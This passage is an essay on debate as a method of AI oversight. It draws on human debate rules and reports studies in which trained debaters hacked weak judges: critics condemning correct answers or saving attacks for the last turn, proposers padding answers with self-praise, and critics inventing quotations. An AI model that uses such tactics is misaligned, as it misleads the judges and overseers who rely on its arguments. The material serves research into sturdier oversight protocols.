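A judge can learn from a debater's choice of reply as well as from the arguments the debater left unanswered. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) presents a small mathematical model of this. Two debaters argue for different outcomes, and a listener has to choose between them. The right outcome is the one that most of five facts favour. Each fact is equally likely to favour either debater, independently of the others. Both debaters know all five facts, but the listener knows none.

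Debaters cannot lie, and each can reveal only facts that favour their own side. If the listener had time for three facts, they could always reach the right outcome by asking one debater to show three favourable ones. Glazer and Rubinstein suppose that there is time for only two, and look for the rule that gives the wrong outcome in the fewest of the 32 possible combinations of facts.

Suppose only one debater speaks, and wins by showing any two favourable facts. This rule fails in ten of the 32 cases, namely those where the speaker has exactly two. Requiring both facts to come from the first three, or both from the last two, reduces the errors to four. If both debaters speak at once, with one fact each, the best possible rule makes five errors on average. The best result comes from letting one debater speak and the other reply, under this rule:

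| Fact the first debater shows | Replies with which the second debater wins |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 only |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or fact 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 only |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or fact 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or fact 4 |

This rule makes only three errors. Under it, fact 2 defeats fact 1 but fact 4 does not, even though all five facts carry equal weight. The rule treats them differently because the second debater chooses which fact to answer with. If fact 2 had favoured the second debater, showing it would have won the debate, so a debater who answers fact 1 with anything else has admitted that fact 2 favours the other side.

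The listener can sometimes learn even more. Suppose the second debater shows a winning fact whenever possible, and otherwise shows the lowest-numbered fact in his favour. If he answers fact 1 with fact 4, the listener can conclude that facts 2 and 3 don't favour him. The first debater must then have facts 1, 2 and 3, which is a majority, so the listener knows for certain who should win after hearing only one fact from each side.

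People seem to make these inferences. The researchers asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, against an opponent who had just shown that it had got worse in Bangkok. Each student could reply with evidence from only one of four cities. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When another 62 students had to answer evidence about Amsterdam, 78% chose Brussels. A city's location doesn't affect whether most capitals improved, but a distant example may suggest that the speaker had no closer one.

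In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein report a similar result for an argument about a band. One friend praises the musician on the far left. About 66% of students thought a reply criticising the musician next to him would be more persuasive than one criticising the musician fourth from the left. These experiments show which replies students expected to be persuasive, but do not test whether listeners who reason this way reach better verdicts.

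The model gives some support to the idea behind the drop rule, since what a debater leaves unsaid can be good evidence. But the listener needs to know a lot to use that evidence. In the model, the second debater knows every fact and always has room for his best reply. In a flood of 20 arguments, an opponent who answers five has shown only that those five were worth answering. The other 15 may include flawed arguments that the opponent would have answered next if there had been room.

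The best rule is also hard to put into practice, because nobody could state it in ordinary language without naming each fact. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a simpler rule for the five-city example, under which a debater must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. That rule makes seven errors instead of three. An AI judge could follow an arbitrary table exactly, but real debates do not come with a numbered list of equally important facts.

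Glazer and Rubinstein mention one procedure that never fails. The first debater claims that three particular facts are in his favour, without proving any of them. The second debater wins if he proves one of the claims false, and otherwise loses. This is a drop rule, because the listener accepts whatever the second debater does not refute. It works because the first debater needs all three claims to be true, so a single refutation is enough, and the second debater always has time for one.

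The same rule would fail if the first debater could list 20 separate reasons and win as long as one survived, because each added reason is another one the opponent might fail to answer. When a case needs every one of its claims, each added claim instead gives the opponent another way to defeat it. Whether it is safe to accept unanswered claims therefore depends partly on whether the case needs all of them or only one.

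### OpenAI's instruction on uncontested claims

OpenAI's debate rules of 2019 contained a mild form of the drop rule. It applied when the debaters conceded every objection before reaching the maximum number of rounds, so the judge had to decide with nothing left to debate. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that any conceded objection would more likely than not have proved valid if debated. Judges were also to assume that there was no obvious objection to an uncontested claim that they would probably have accepted.

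Treating an unanswered claim as having no obvious flaw is weaker than treating it as true, as policy debate does, because a claim can be false without having an obvious flaw. The format's tight limits also left less room for flooding, so a debater who saw an obvious flaw could usually point it out, much as in the four-argument example above.

Even so, Barnes and colleagues wrote that they were "pretty sure" the instruction was wrong. Their reason concerns debaters' incentives to contest a point, not running out of space, because whoever wins a challenged objection wins the entire debate.

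In one example, a dishonest debater currently has a 10% chance of winning. That debater should raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, however poor it is. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if doing so gives her a better chance of winning than conceding it. Suppose the objection would persuade the judge 15% of the time, and conceding it would leave the honest debater with an 88% chance of winning. Challenging it would lower her chance to 85%, so she concedes. The judge then assumes the objection was probably valid, even though the judge would have rejected it 85% of the time.

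Their example is about conceded objections, but the same reasoning applies to claims that nobody contests. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning and notices a real flaw in one of her opponent's claims, but thinks the judge would accept her objection only 70% of the time. If she raises it, her opponent can challenge it and make the whole debate depend on it, which raises his chance of winning from 10% to 30% and lowers hers to 70%, so she does better to say nothing. The judge then wrongly assumes that the claim has no obvious flaw that the judge would probably accept as real. She had enough room to object and knew what was wrong, so neither a tighter limit on arguments nor a more capable debater would have solved the problem.

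The instruction is difficult to correct because what a judge should infer from silence depends on when debaters stay silent, which in turn depends on what they expect the judge to infer. The honest debater in this example might find it worth objecting if judges gave more weight to uncontested claims, and would have even less reason to object if they gave less. An instruction that is accurate for one pair of debaters can therefore become inaccurate as training changes their behaviour.

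Researchers could measure this on questions with known answers. They would count how often the claims that debaters left uncontested were true, separately for debaters who had used up their word limit and those who had not. They would repeat the count at several points during training. If the share of true claims fell as the debaters improved at winning, judges would be giving too much credit to uncontested claims.

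## Who must prove what, and by which turn?

A judge should count silence against a debater only if that debater was required to answer. Debating rules use the burden of proof, the duty to reply and presumption to determine what each debater must do, and people often confuse the three.

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim. Bodlović (2020) describes a broad sense of the term, in which people have to support a position once an opponent challenges, rejects or contradicts it. A debater whose argument has met an objection has a duty to reply, which American debaters call the burden of rebuttal or rejoinder. Presumption decides who wins if the debate leaves the matter unsettled. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden of proof and the presumption favours the defendant, so jurors who remain in doubt should acquit.

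Policy debate gives the burden of proof to the affirmative team, which argues for a new policy. According to Snider's *The Code of the Debater* (2008), that team has to show in its first speech that a serious problem exists, that present arrangements will not solve it, and that a specific plan would. *Rules of Debate*, a summary of George Musgrave's 1957 handbook, states the general principle as "He who asserts must prove."

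Nobody can follow that principle literally, because every proof consists of further assertions. Jacobs (2020), in *Recovery and Reconstruction of Principles of Academic Debate as Dialectical Model*, argues that debaters instead let a claim that looks adequate stand until someone gives a reason against it. The claim's defender then has to reply, and an adequate reply passes the duty back to the objector. Even the weakest objection needs an answer, if only to point out that it is inadequate. Jacobs concludes that spreading would be impossible without this duty to reply. Flooding therefore depends less on who must prove the original claim than on how little an objection needs before the other side must answer it.

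### Who gains from an unsettled debate

Rutledge (2000), in *Government’s Defense of the Status Quo*, distinguishes two kinds of presumption. Natural presumption favours existing arrangements, because they have at least proved workable and change carries unknown risks. Artificial presumption is an agreed way to break ties, like the baseball convention that a runner is safe if he and the ball reach the base at the same time. An AI debate about a proposed solution to a mathematics problem involves no existing arrangement, so its designer has to pick an artificial presumption.

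That choice affects who benefits from confusing the judge. Suppose the winner of a debate receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0.

| Rule for an unsettled debate | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward | Who gains by confusing the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic wins | 0 | 1 | A critic attacking a correct answer |
| The proposer wins | 1 | 0 | A proposer defending a wrong answer |
| They share the reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | Whichever side would otherwise lose |

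The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a version of the last rule. A judge who thinks one debater argued much better can still stay at 50–50 if neither has given a fully satisfactory reason to believe an answer. This is sensible when the judge only wants to know the truth, since it avoids a forced guess. But if the verdict is used as a training reward, a losing debater can get half the reward by making the debate unintelligible.

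### Cheap objections and hidden flaws

Suppose the proposer has to defend every step of a correct solution, and the critic wins if the judge upholds a single objection. Every objection is unfounded, but the judge upholds each one 5% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, the critic wins 5% of debates with one objection, 40% with ten, and 64% with 20. But a judge who has just dismissed nine bad objections may well be more suspicious of the tenth, which would help the proposer.

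Making the critic prove its objections removes this advantage but creates one for the proposer. Suppose a solution contains one wrong step, and the critic doesn't know which step it is and has time to check only five. In a ten-step solution, the critic finds the error half the time. If the proposer stretches the solution to 50 steps, the critic finds it only 10% of the time. Flooding again works by using up the other side's capacity, though it doesn't hurt a critic that already knows where the error is.

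Applying the prima facie test to critics is a compromise in which the proposer has to answer an objection only if it is specific and the judge can check it. This works only if the judge does check. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge and the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to verify rather than testimony to summarise. In the three of five model pairings that met both conditions, debate raised judges' scores by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only a one-sided defence. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers.) Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

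### Assuming that one debater is perfectly honest

OpenAI's 2019 rules tried to make the judge's task easier by changing what a debater had to prove. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and never misled anyone. A debater should lose if the judge saw compelling evidence that they had lied or misled. The judge could take any claim both debaters agreed on as true. The judge could then look for a lie instead of weighing two whole cases, which can be much harder.

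The researchers knew that the assumption would sometimes be false, but they argued that it only has to hold when an honest debater faces a dishonest one. If honesty wins more than half the time against every dishonest strategy, it is the best way to play. It doesn't matter how judges handle a debate between two liars, because debaters playing as well as possible would never both lie.

The instruction, like the 2018 rule that one exposed flaw loses the debate, is a strong defence against a flood of false claims but a weaker one against true claims that mislead. Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters break a problem down in the wrong way and then make individually true statements within that framework. A judge who does not understand the problem may never see why the framework is wrong.

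Honest debaters also make mistakes. If 2% of an honest debater's claims contain a slip that looks like a lie, a case of five claims has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a case of 20 claims has a 33% chance. So the rule discourages both sides from making long cases, including cases that need to be long.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledged a further difficulty with training. Early on, both debaters will say false things. If judges reward only complete honesty, a model that lies less than before may gain nothing, and so may never learn to stop lying. A commenter on their write-up suggested that the debater who lies more would tend to get caught first, which would reward small improvements.

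For example, suppose each debater makes one claim per round, the opponent exposes every lie, and the first exposed lie loses. One debater lies in 10% of its claims and the other in 50%. The more honest debater wins 82% of debates, the other wins 9%, and in the remaining 9% both first lie in the same round. If the less honest debater cuts its lies to 30%, it wins 19% of debates, so it gains by lying less. This incentive requires the judge to stop at the first exposed lie. Over ten rounds, even the more honest debater would lie at least once in 65% of debates, and a judge who read to the end would often find that both had lied. The commenter added that the effect depends on how judges treat irrelevant lies, because a debater caught in one will argue that the point never mattered.

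### A critic that learned to condemn correct answers

In July 2026, Lennie Wells and colleagues reported what debaters learned under rules that required very little of the critic. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection.

In the shorter version, the judge ruled after one proposal and one critique. In the longer version, the proposer then replied to the critique, and the critic replied last. The team ran the experiment with a weak judge, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and with a stronger one, Qwen3-30B-A3B itself. For comparison, they trained one proposer to convince the judge without a critic, and another to give answers that matched the known solutions. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems.

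Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both forms of debate produced better proposals than training without a critic, but worse than training on the known solutions. The stronger judge could already tell right proposals from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, and the results with that judge were too close to separate.

Meanwhile, in the longer debates, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The stronger judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

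The reason, transcripts showed, was that the critic had learned to attack every proposal in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found an error, sometimes by demanding a stricter standard of proof. In the longer version, it also learned to agree at first that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers called these the "spurious-critique" and "back-stab" strategies. Neither needs much text, so this was not flooding by volume, but it exploited the same imbalance because the critic faced no penalty for an unfounded objection.

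Proposals improved even as judges rejected correct ones more often, because the training method compared each proposal's reward with the average for the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight proposals, four of them correct, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct ones but only 5% of the wrong ones. The average acceptance rate is 12.5%, so correct proposals still earn more than average, and the model learns to write more like them. If the critic's attacks worked equally well on correct and wrong proposals, that difference would disappear, and training would no longer favor correct proposals.

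Wells and colleagues mainly blamed two features of their rules. The critic was always rewarded for persuading the judge that the proposal was wrong and never for being honest, and the critic always spoke last. They expected similar behaviour from other models and on other tasks under the same rules.

The evidence for debate's benefits is thin. The published curves come from one run of each set-up, and results can vary considerably between runs. The team had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for training without a critic. It had not tested a critic that stayed fixed while the proposer learned, or tried removing a prompt instruction that encouraged debaters to seek the truth. The critic's strategies are better supported, because they appeared with both judges and are visible in the transcripts, but how often they occur elsewhere is unknown.

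### Keeping new arguments out of the last turn

Human debaters were using late attacks more than a century ago. In early American college debates, Jacobs recounts, each side could divide its total time among its speeches. Some affirmative debaters gave a minimal opening and then overwhelmed the negative side in their closing speech, a tactic now known as "sandbagging". By the 1920s, this annoyed people enough that organisers limited the length of each speech.

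Policy debate also separates constructive speeches, which build the arguments, from rebuttals, which may only continue them. Snider gives this order for high-school debates:

| Speech | Team | Minutes | New issues allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Affirmative | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | Negative | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | Affirmative | 8 | Yes, for the last time |
| 4 | Negative | 8 | Yes, for the last time |
| 5 | Negative | 4 | No |
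| 6 | Affirmative | 4 | No |
| 7 | Negative | 4 | No |
| 8 | Affirmative | 4 | No |

The ban protects the opponent's chance to respond. In *New Arguments in Rebuttals*, Schumacher explains that opponents cannot question a speaker about a late argument, have little time to answer it, and have usually planned their remaining speeches already. If the negative team has argued that a plan would harm the environment, it may bring more evidence of this in a rebuttal, but it may not add a new argument that the plan would offend an ally. *Rules of Debate* also requires the affirmative to answer the main negative arguments before its final speech, if possible.

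The order of speeches reverses halfway through, so that the affirmative, which has the burden of proof, also has the last word. This remedy for late arguments has made flooding easier, because the negative team speaks for 12 minutes in a row and the affirmative then has four minutes to reply. At the speeds in the earlier example, 12 minutes is enough for 72 assertions and four minutes for only eight refutations. Snider calls that reply one of the most difficult speeches in the debate.

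According to Rutledge, some debaters justify a presumption for the negative as compensation for the affirmative speaking first and last, but it is hard to know whether these advantages balance. In the American parliamentary league he studied, the side with the burden of proof was losing about 60% of debates. Short preparation time probably contributed, so the figure does not isolate the effect of presumption. Designers of AI debates could measure such effects directly by running the same debate with different speaking orders.

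### Would these rules have stopped the AI critic?

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post, recommends both the ban and the reversed order. Its author, a former policy debater, had seen an earlier presentation of the work by Wells and colleagues.

The ban would have ruled out the back-stab, because a critic that had found no fault in its first turn could not announce one in its last. It would not have stopped a critic from making the same unfounded attack from the start. In the shorter debates it would have had no effect, since the critic's only turn was also the last. Letting the proposer speak last would allow it to answer the critic's final attack, but would also let a proposer with a wrong answer finish on an excuse that the critic had no turn left to refute.

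Someone also has to decide what counts as new. Schumacher's league, NCFCA, leaves this to judges and has no formal rule, partly because officials who did not see the debate could not enforce one fairly or quickly. A written AI debate leaves a complete record, which removes that obstacle. But a weak judge may still struggle to tell a new objection from a better explanation of an old one.

In the comments on the post, Ethan Elasky, a former Lincoln-Douglas debater who works on AI debate, suggested a more flexible ban. Each side sets out its full case in its first speech, and anything added later must respond directly to a new development. If the proposer changes a step during its rebuttal, the critic may attack the change, but not a step it could have challenged earlier.

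Elasky suggested having the two sides speak simultaneously, and Wells's team suggested the same for the final statements only. This stops the critic from tailoring its last statement to the proposer's. But the critic can still save an attack for that turn, when the proposer is writing at the same time and cannot answer it. Elasky therefore recommended combining simultaneous speeches with the ban. OpenAI's researchers had adopted simultaneous moves in 2019 for similar reasons. They also had both debaters build their own case, after noticing that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack a dishonest argument.

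Elasky also suggests, drawing on the OpenAI work, that a debater could give up part of its reward for another round. Suppose each extra round reduces its reward by 0.1. If a false attack in the last turn has cut the proposer's chance of winning to 30% and a reply would restore it to 80%, the extra round is clearly worthwhile. If the attack is sound and a reply would raise the chance only from 5% to 10%, the proposer does better to keep its reward. But a critic could use unfounded attacks to make an honest proposer give up reward again and again.

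Penalties address unfounded objections more directly. Wells and colleagues suggested a large one for a critic whose objection the proposer can show to be spurious. Whether any penalty works depends on the judge. Let winning be worth 1 and staying silent 0, and let the penalty be L. A spurious objection wins with probability p and draws the penalty with probability q. A sound objection wins with probability s and wrongly draws the penalty with probability r. The critic will avoid spurious objections but still raise sound ones if

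p/q < L < s/r.

If p is 0.6, q is 0.2, s is 0.7 and r is 0.1, any penalty between 3 and 7 will work. But if the judge wrongly penalises sound objections 30% of the time, the upper limit falls to about 2.3, below the lower limit of 3. A penalty large enough to deter spurious objections would then deter sound ones too. Training the debaters would also change these probabilities, because a proposer would learn to make sound objections look spurious.

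### What former debaters make of human formats

Elasky doubted that researchers would gain much by exploring more human debate formats, and so did David Africa, a former parliamentary debate champion who also commented on the post. Both thought researchers can learn more from human debate about how AI debate could fail than about how to design it.

Africa's main evidence was that competitive debaters speak very fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them for it. He had seen similar behaviour in experiments with AI. He also warned against copying the roles. AI debaters tend to agree too readily, but training them to be aggressive could have effects outside the debate. Adding many specialised speeches also makes it harder to analyse what a model will learn by playing against itself.

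Elasky's objection comes from the theory of debate. A human team has to present its whole case in the constructive speeches, but the 2018 proposal was designed for cases far too large to write out. If the debaters must write everything out, the judge can settle only questions in a smaller class called MA, in which a fast judge that can use random numbers checks a single complete proof. In a recursive debate, useful arguments appear late by design, because nobody knows in advance which sub-claim will be disputed. A strict ban on new arguments would stop the debaters from following the dispute to a point that the judge can decide. Elasky's rule about new developments avoids this problem if each new argument concerns the sub-claim in dispute.

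The post's author accepted much of this but replied that competitive debate rules have been refined for decades against people trying to exploit them. He proposed testing a policy-debate format alongside a simpler one. That seems reasonable for individual rules such as the ban, which can be adopted without the rest of policy debate.

### Do extra rounds protect the judge?

Longer debates give a dishonest debater more opportunities, but also give the opponent a chance to answer. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening the judge caused judge hacking to appear earlier in training, and that adding a round of debate could compensate.

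Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined the effect of rounds more closely in July 2026, without training any debaters. The researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the judge picks its favourite. Raising N imitates stronger training pressure because it selects more strongly for whatever the judge likes. They could apply the same selection to rebuttals and to critiques, favouring the critiques that most reduced the proposer's chance of winning.

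Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. For each question, they collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500. The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs from miniF2F-LEAN. The team chose questions that Sonnet sometimes solved, but no more than 60% of the time.

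Without a critic, raising N from 1 to 20 on the programming problems made the judge more likely to accept the chosen solution even though it was less likely to be correct, a failure called judge hacking. On the visual puzzles, selecting by the judge's preferences in the same way raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the formal proofs. A rebuttal from the proposer further raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles, but on the proofs it lowered accuracy and made the judge more likely to accept them.

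More rounds also mean more text, so the researchers gave a proposer working alone as much room to think as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs. The broad pattern held on 30 other questions chosen at random from those Sonnet solved only some of the time.

Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference overall. A follow-up comment on the study suggested that most of the benefit came from averaging the judge's verdicts over many ordinary critiques. This approach could allow many objections without flooding anyone, because the judge reads each critique in a separate debate.

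These results fit the accuracy gains that Wells and colleagues found, but they are weaker evidence about the critic's bad habits. Arcadia's researchers measured whether the chosen solutions were correct, and in Wells and colleagues' study the proposals also improved while the verdicts got worse. In Arcadia's longest debates the proposer had the last word, so a critic could not save an attack for the end. Best-of-N selection also works on one question at a time, whereas training can teach a model a habit that works on almost every question, such as condemning every proposal. The researchers named this as a limitation.

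Their prompts also forbade the critic to concede, even when the solution was correct. With its reasoning switched off, the critic would often list several supposed flaws and withdraw them before reaching a real one. The researchers noted that by then the judge had become suspicious of the critic. Unfounded objections can therefore reduce the judge's trust in the critic even without a formal penalty, at least when the critic admits they were unfounded.

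Two critiques of one programming solution show why it matters whether the judge checks the evidence. The solution used an incorrect formula for a random walk. Both critics tested it by calculating the average number of steps needed to visit both ends of a row of three points, starting from the middle. The formula gives 6. One critic also calculated 6, concluded that the formula happened to be right, and left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. The other calculated 4, called this a definitive counterexample, and reduced the proposer's chance to zero. The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and crossing to the other takes four more on average. The winning critic was right that the formula fails in this case, but its own answer was also wrong, and the judge accepted it.

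## Do limits on length and number work?

In preliminary runs for an August 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind set no limit on the length of a critic's critiques, which grew until the critic was winning on almost every problem. They report in a post about the study that accuracy collapsed in these runs. When they limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, training stayed stable and the proposer's answers improved.

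### A word limit in training

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out test problems. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

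The critic's prompt stated the word limit, and a critic that exceeded it lost reward in proportion to the excess. The limit did not apply to the critic's private reasoning, which the judge never saw, or to the proposer's solution.

| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after a debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

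Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on a judge's votes alone and training on the correct answers. With a critic, the proposer's accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued. Without one, accuracy fell while the proposer's reward kept rising. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer who has no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

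The proposer without a critic had learned a kind of flooding. It filled its solutions with approving comments in the voices of the judge and an imaginary critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. In one problem, the proposer had to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left in a pile. It answered 128 (the correct answer is 704), then added paragraph after paragraph assuring itself that the logic was clean and the judge would follow it, and the judge accepted the answer.

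In the debates, the proposer's solution had no word limit either, yet the proposer did not show these habits late in training. Having an opponent seems to have restrained the proposer without a cap, whereas the critic, which spoke last in the main experiments, needed a cap.

It is less certain how much of the stability came from the word limit. The evidence about unlimited critiques comes from preliminary runs, for which the team published no curves. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. Slower learning may therefore explain some of the delay in judge hacking.

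The study also gives little evidence about which limit is best. The 74.7% figure pools four debate runs, one at each limit (50, 100 and 150 words) and one with a different prompt for the critic. The team reports that training and peak accuracy looked similar at all three limits, and that the debate runs varied about as much as three runs without a critic that differed only in their random seed. With one run at each limit, a difference of about a percentage point could easily go unnoticed. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy held. Trouble therefore begins somewhere above 150 words, at least with this judge, but the published runs do not show where.

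### Caps and prices

A designer can cap the number of arguments, cap their total length, or let debaters add as much as they like and charge for each addition. Kenton and colleagues call their rule a word limit, but it works as a price that starts at a threshold. If the critic writes w words against a limit of W, and r is the proposer's share of the votes, the critic receives

(1 − r) − λ × max(0, w − W),

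where λ is the penalty per extra word. The team does not give λ, but its size matters. Each of the eight votes is worth 0.125. If λ were 0.001, another 100 words would cost 0.1, and the critic would gain by writing them whenever they won over a single vote. If λ were 0.002, they would have to win two. The rule holds only while the penalty outweighs the judge's verbosity bias. A hard cap, which cuts the text off at W words, avoids this problem but may cut off an objection before it reaches its point.

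The critic's prompt also limited the number of complaints by telling the critic to find the single error that changed the final answer and to ignore minor issues. No penalty enforced this limit, and in one published debate the critic got around it. The proposer had correctly found both solutions to a problem about logarithms. The critic announced a "single, outcome-changing error" and then made three complaints: that the proposer had applied a condition inconsistently, had ruled out another value for a bad reason, and had not proved that there were no further solutions. The judge checked the complaints and rejected them.

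A debater can usually fit several arguments under one heading, so a cap on the number of arguments requires someone to decide what counts as a single argument. This is difficult even for careful readers. Suttle and Lillis found that their two annotators agreed on the count for only one submission in 50. Words and characters are much easier to count.

Limiting the length of each step did not help either. In another experiment without a critic, the team had the proposer write its solution as numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check them one by one. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and eventually fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics.

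### What a short critique leaves out

Even with a word limit, the critic relied partly on emphasis, especially at 150 words. It used bold type and capitals, and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". When the team weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. A word limit does little against such bluffs, or against the harsh, unfounded critiques that Wells and colleagues observed, because both can be very short.

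Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limit stops an honest critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, even where a fuller explanation might help the judge.

In one of their examples, from a run with a 100-word limit, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and answered about 15.86. This answer assumed that a certain sum could fall as low as 3.62. The critic correctly objected that at this value a cubic equation would have only one real root, when the problem required three. The true minimum is about 15.97. But the critic didn't show why there was only one root, and the judge worked through a long derivation of its own before agreeing. To a judge who could not do the algebra, the critic's confident, technical assertion would have looked the same as a bluff.

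The limit restricted only what the critic could explain, because it could reason privately for as long as it liked. Explaining what it found may be the harder part. When the team rewarded the critic using the correct answers in a separate experiment, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. It improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to persuade.

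They can tolerate poor critiques because they discard the critiques after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. In their view, the critic may even lie, as long as the proposer learns to give correct and honest answers. Anyone who wants people to learn from reading the debates would have to give more weight to the loss of clarity.

### Ambiguity in 250 characters

OpenAI's 2019 rules were much tighter. Barnes and colleagues allowed 250 characters for an argument and the statement it supported, so four claims and that statement got 50 characters each, or about eight words. A debater who made ten objections would have 25 characters for each. This is a sensible defence against flooding, since a debater who adds objections has less room to explain any of them.

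But eight words are rarely enough to define a term. A debater might claim, for instance, that there are five prime numbers up to 10, of which three are no greater than 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The second group contains two primes only if "between" includes 5, in which case the debater has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, that group contains only 7. The argument fails on either reading, but a dishonest debater can switch between them depending on which part the opponent challenges.

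This happened in OpenAI's physics debates, in a debate about an iceberg that floats in a full tub of water and has a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. But a floating object always pushes aside its own weight in water, and losing the air makes almost no difference to the iceberg's weight.

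Suppose the iceberg weighs 900 kilograms, so that it displaces 900 litres of water.

| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 800 litres | 900 litres |
| Air | 100 litres | 0 |
| Total | 900 litres | 900 litres |

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, from 800 to 900 litres, but the extra ice only takes up space that the air occupied, so the water stays where it is. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. When the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, the dishonest one could say he meant the ice, and when she denied that the water would spill, he could say he meant everything below the waterline.

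The character limit made this hard to expose. The dishonest argument takes about 130 characters. The sample reply from Barnes and colleagues uses about 220 of the 250 characters allowed to point out that the opponent first implied an increase in total displacement and later defended only an increase for the ice. A judge who has lost track of the earlier round may still not follow it. In practice, such replies did not work reliably. Judges also could not simply rule against whoever was vague, because honest debaters had the same limit and were vague too.

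A longer limit would help in this example, but not in general. Some concepts take more text to define than a judge can read, and the researchers expected the problem to be worse for subjects less familiar than water and ice.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Barnes and colleagues' solution lets a debater question a version of the opponent from earlier in the debate. With an AI system, this means saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy a question, with the question and answer each limited to 200 characters. The judge sees only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time.

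The copy must be an old one because an old copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent will attack. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice.

- If the copy answers that it means only the ice, she attacks the conclusion. The water spills only if the total displacement increases, and the argument no longer says that it does.
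- If the copy answers that it means the ice and the air, she attacks the claim that displacement increases, since the air doesn't sink lower but escapes.
- If the copy refuses to choose, she rephrases the question, and if it still refuses, she shows the judge that her opponent is being evasive.

The dishonest debater could also answer differently each time, but then his opponent can quote two answers that contradict each other. He can't win, because no definition makes both halves of the argument true.

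The same method works in principle for a computation whose intermediate states are too large to write down. A dishonest debater can describe the halfway state so loosely that it seems to fit both halves of the computation, and the honest debater then cannot tell which half to challenge. But if she can ask an early copy of her opponent for any single digit of that state, her opponent has in effect committed to every digit. Barnes and colleagues used this method to extend debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. Their result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

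Human players cannot copy themselves, so if an answer surprised the opponent, the team had them go back to the disputed phrase and replay the debate from there. The team also designed a version played in pairs, in which a partner who had seen only the early part of the debate would answer the same question. It had not tried this version when it published the rules.

Debaters can also flood cross-examination, because the rules let them put the same question to a copy about ten times and show the judge whichever answer they like. If an honest debater gives a careless answer 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance of at least one in ten attempts, and judges had instructions to treat compelling evidence of a lie as decisive. A simple correction would be to show the judge a count of all the answers, since one odd answer in ten looks like a slip and an even split looks like evasion. A commenter on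 the write-up had a related worry that, in the two-person version, a debater could ask something so obscure that even honest partners would disagree. The researchers were also unsure how the rule would work in training, because it rewards a model for coordinating with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent.

Cross-examination also fails when every claim is true and clearly defined but together they suggest something false, because an honest debater who has to attack a single claim has no flawed one to pick. By 2020, Barnes and Christiano had added a question to each round about which answer the claims in that round support. The honest debater could continue the debate on that question and explain why the claims were misleading.

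### How debaters adapt to a cap

Policy debate caps speaking time, and debaters responded with spreading. The clock limited only the time that the judge spent listening.

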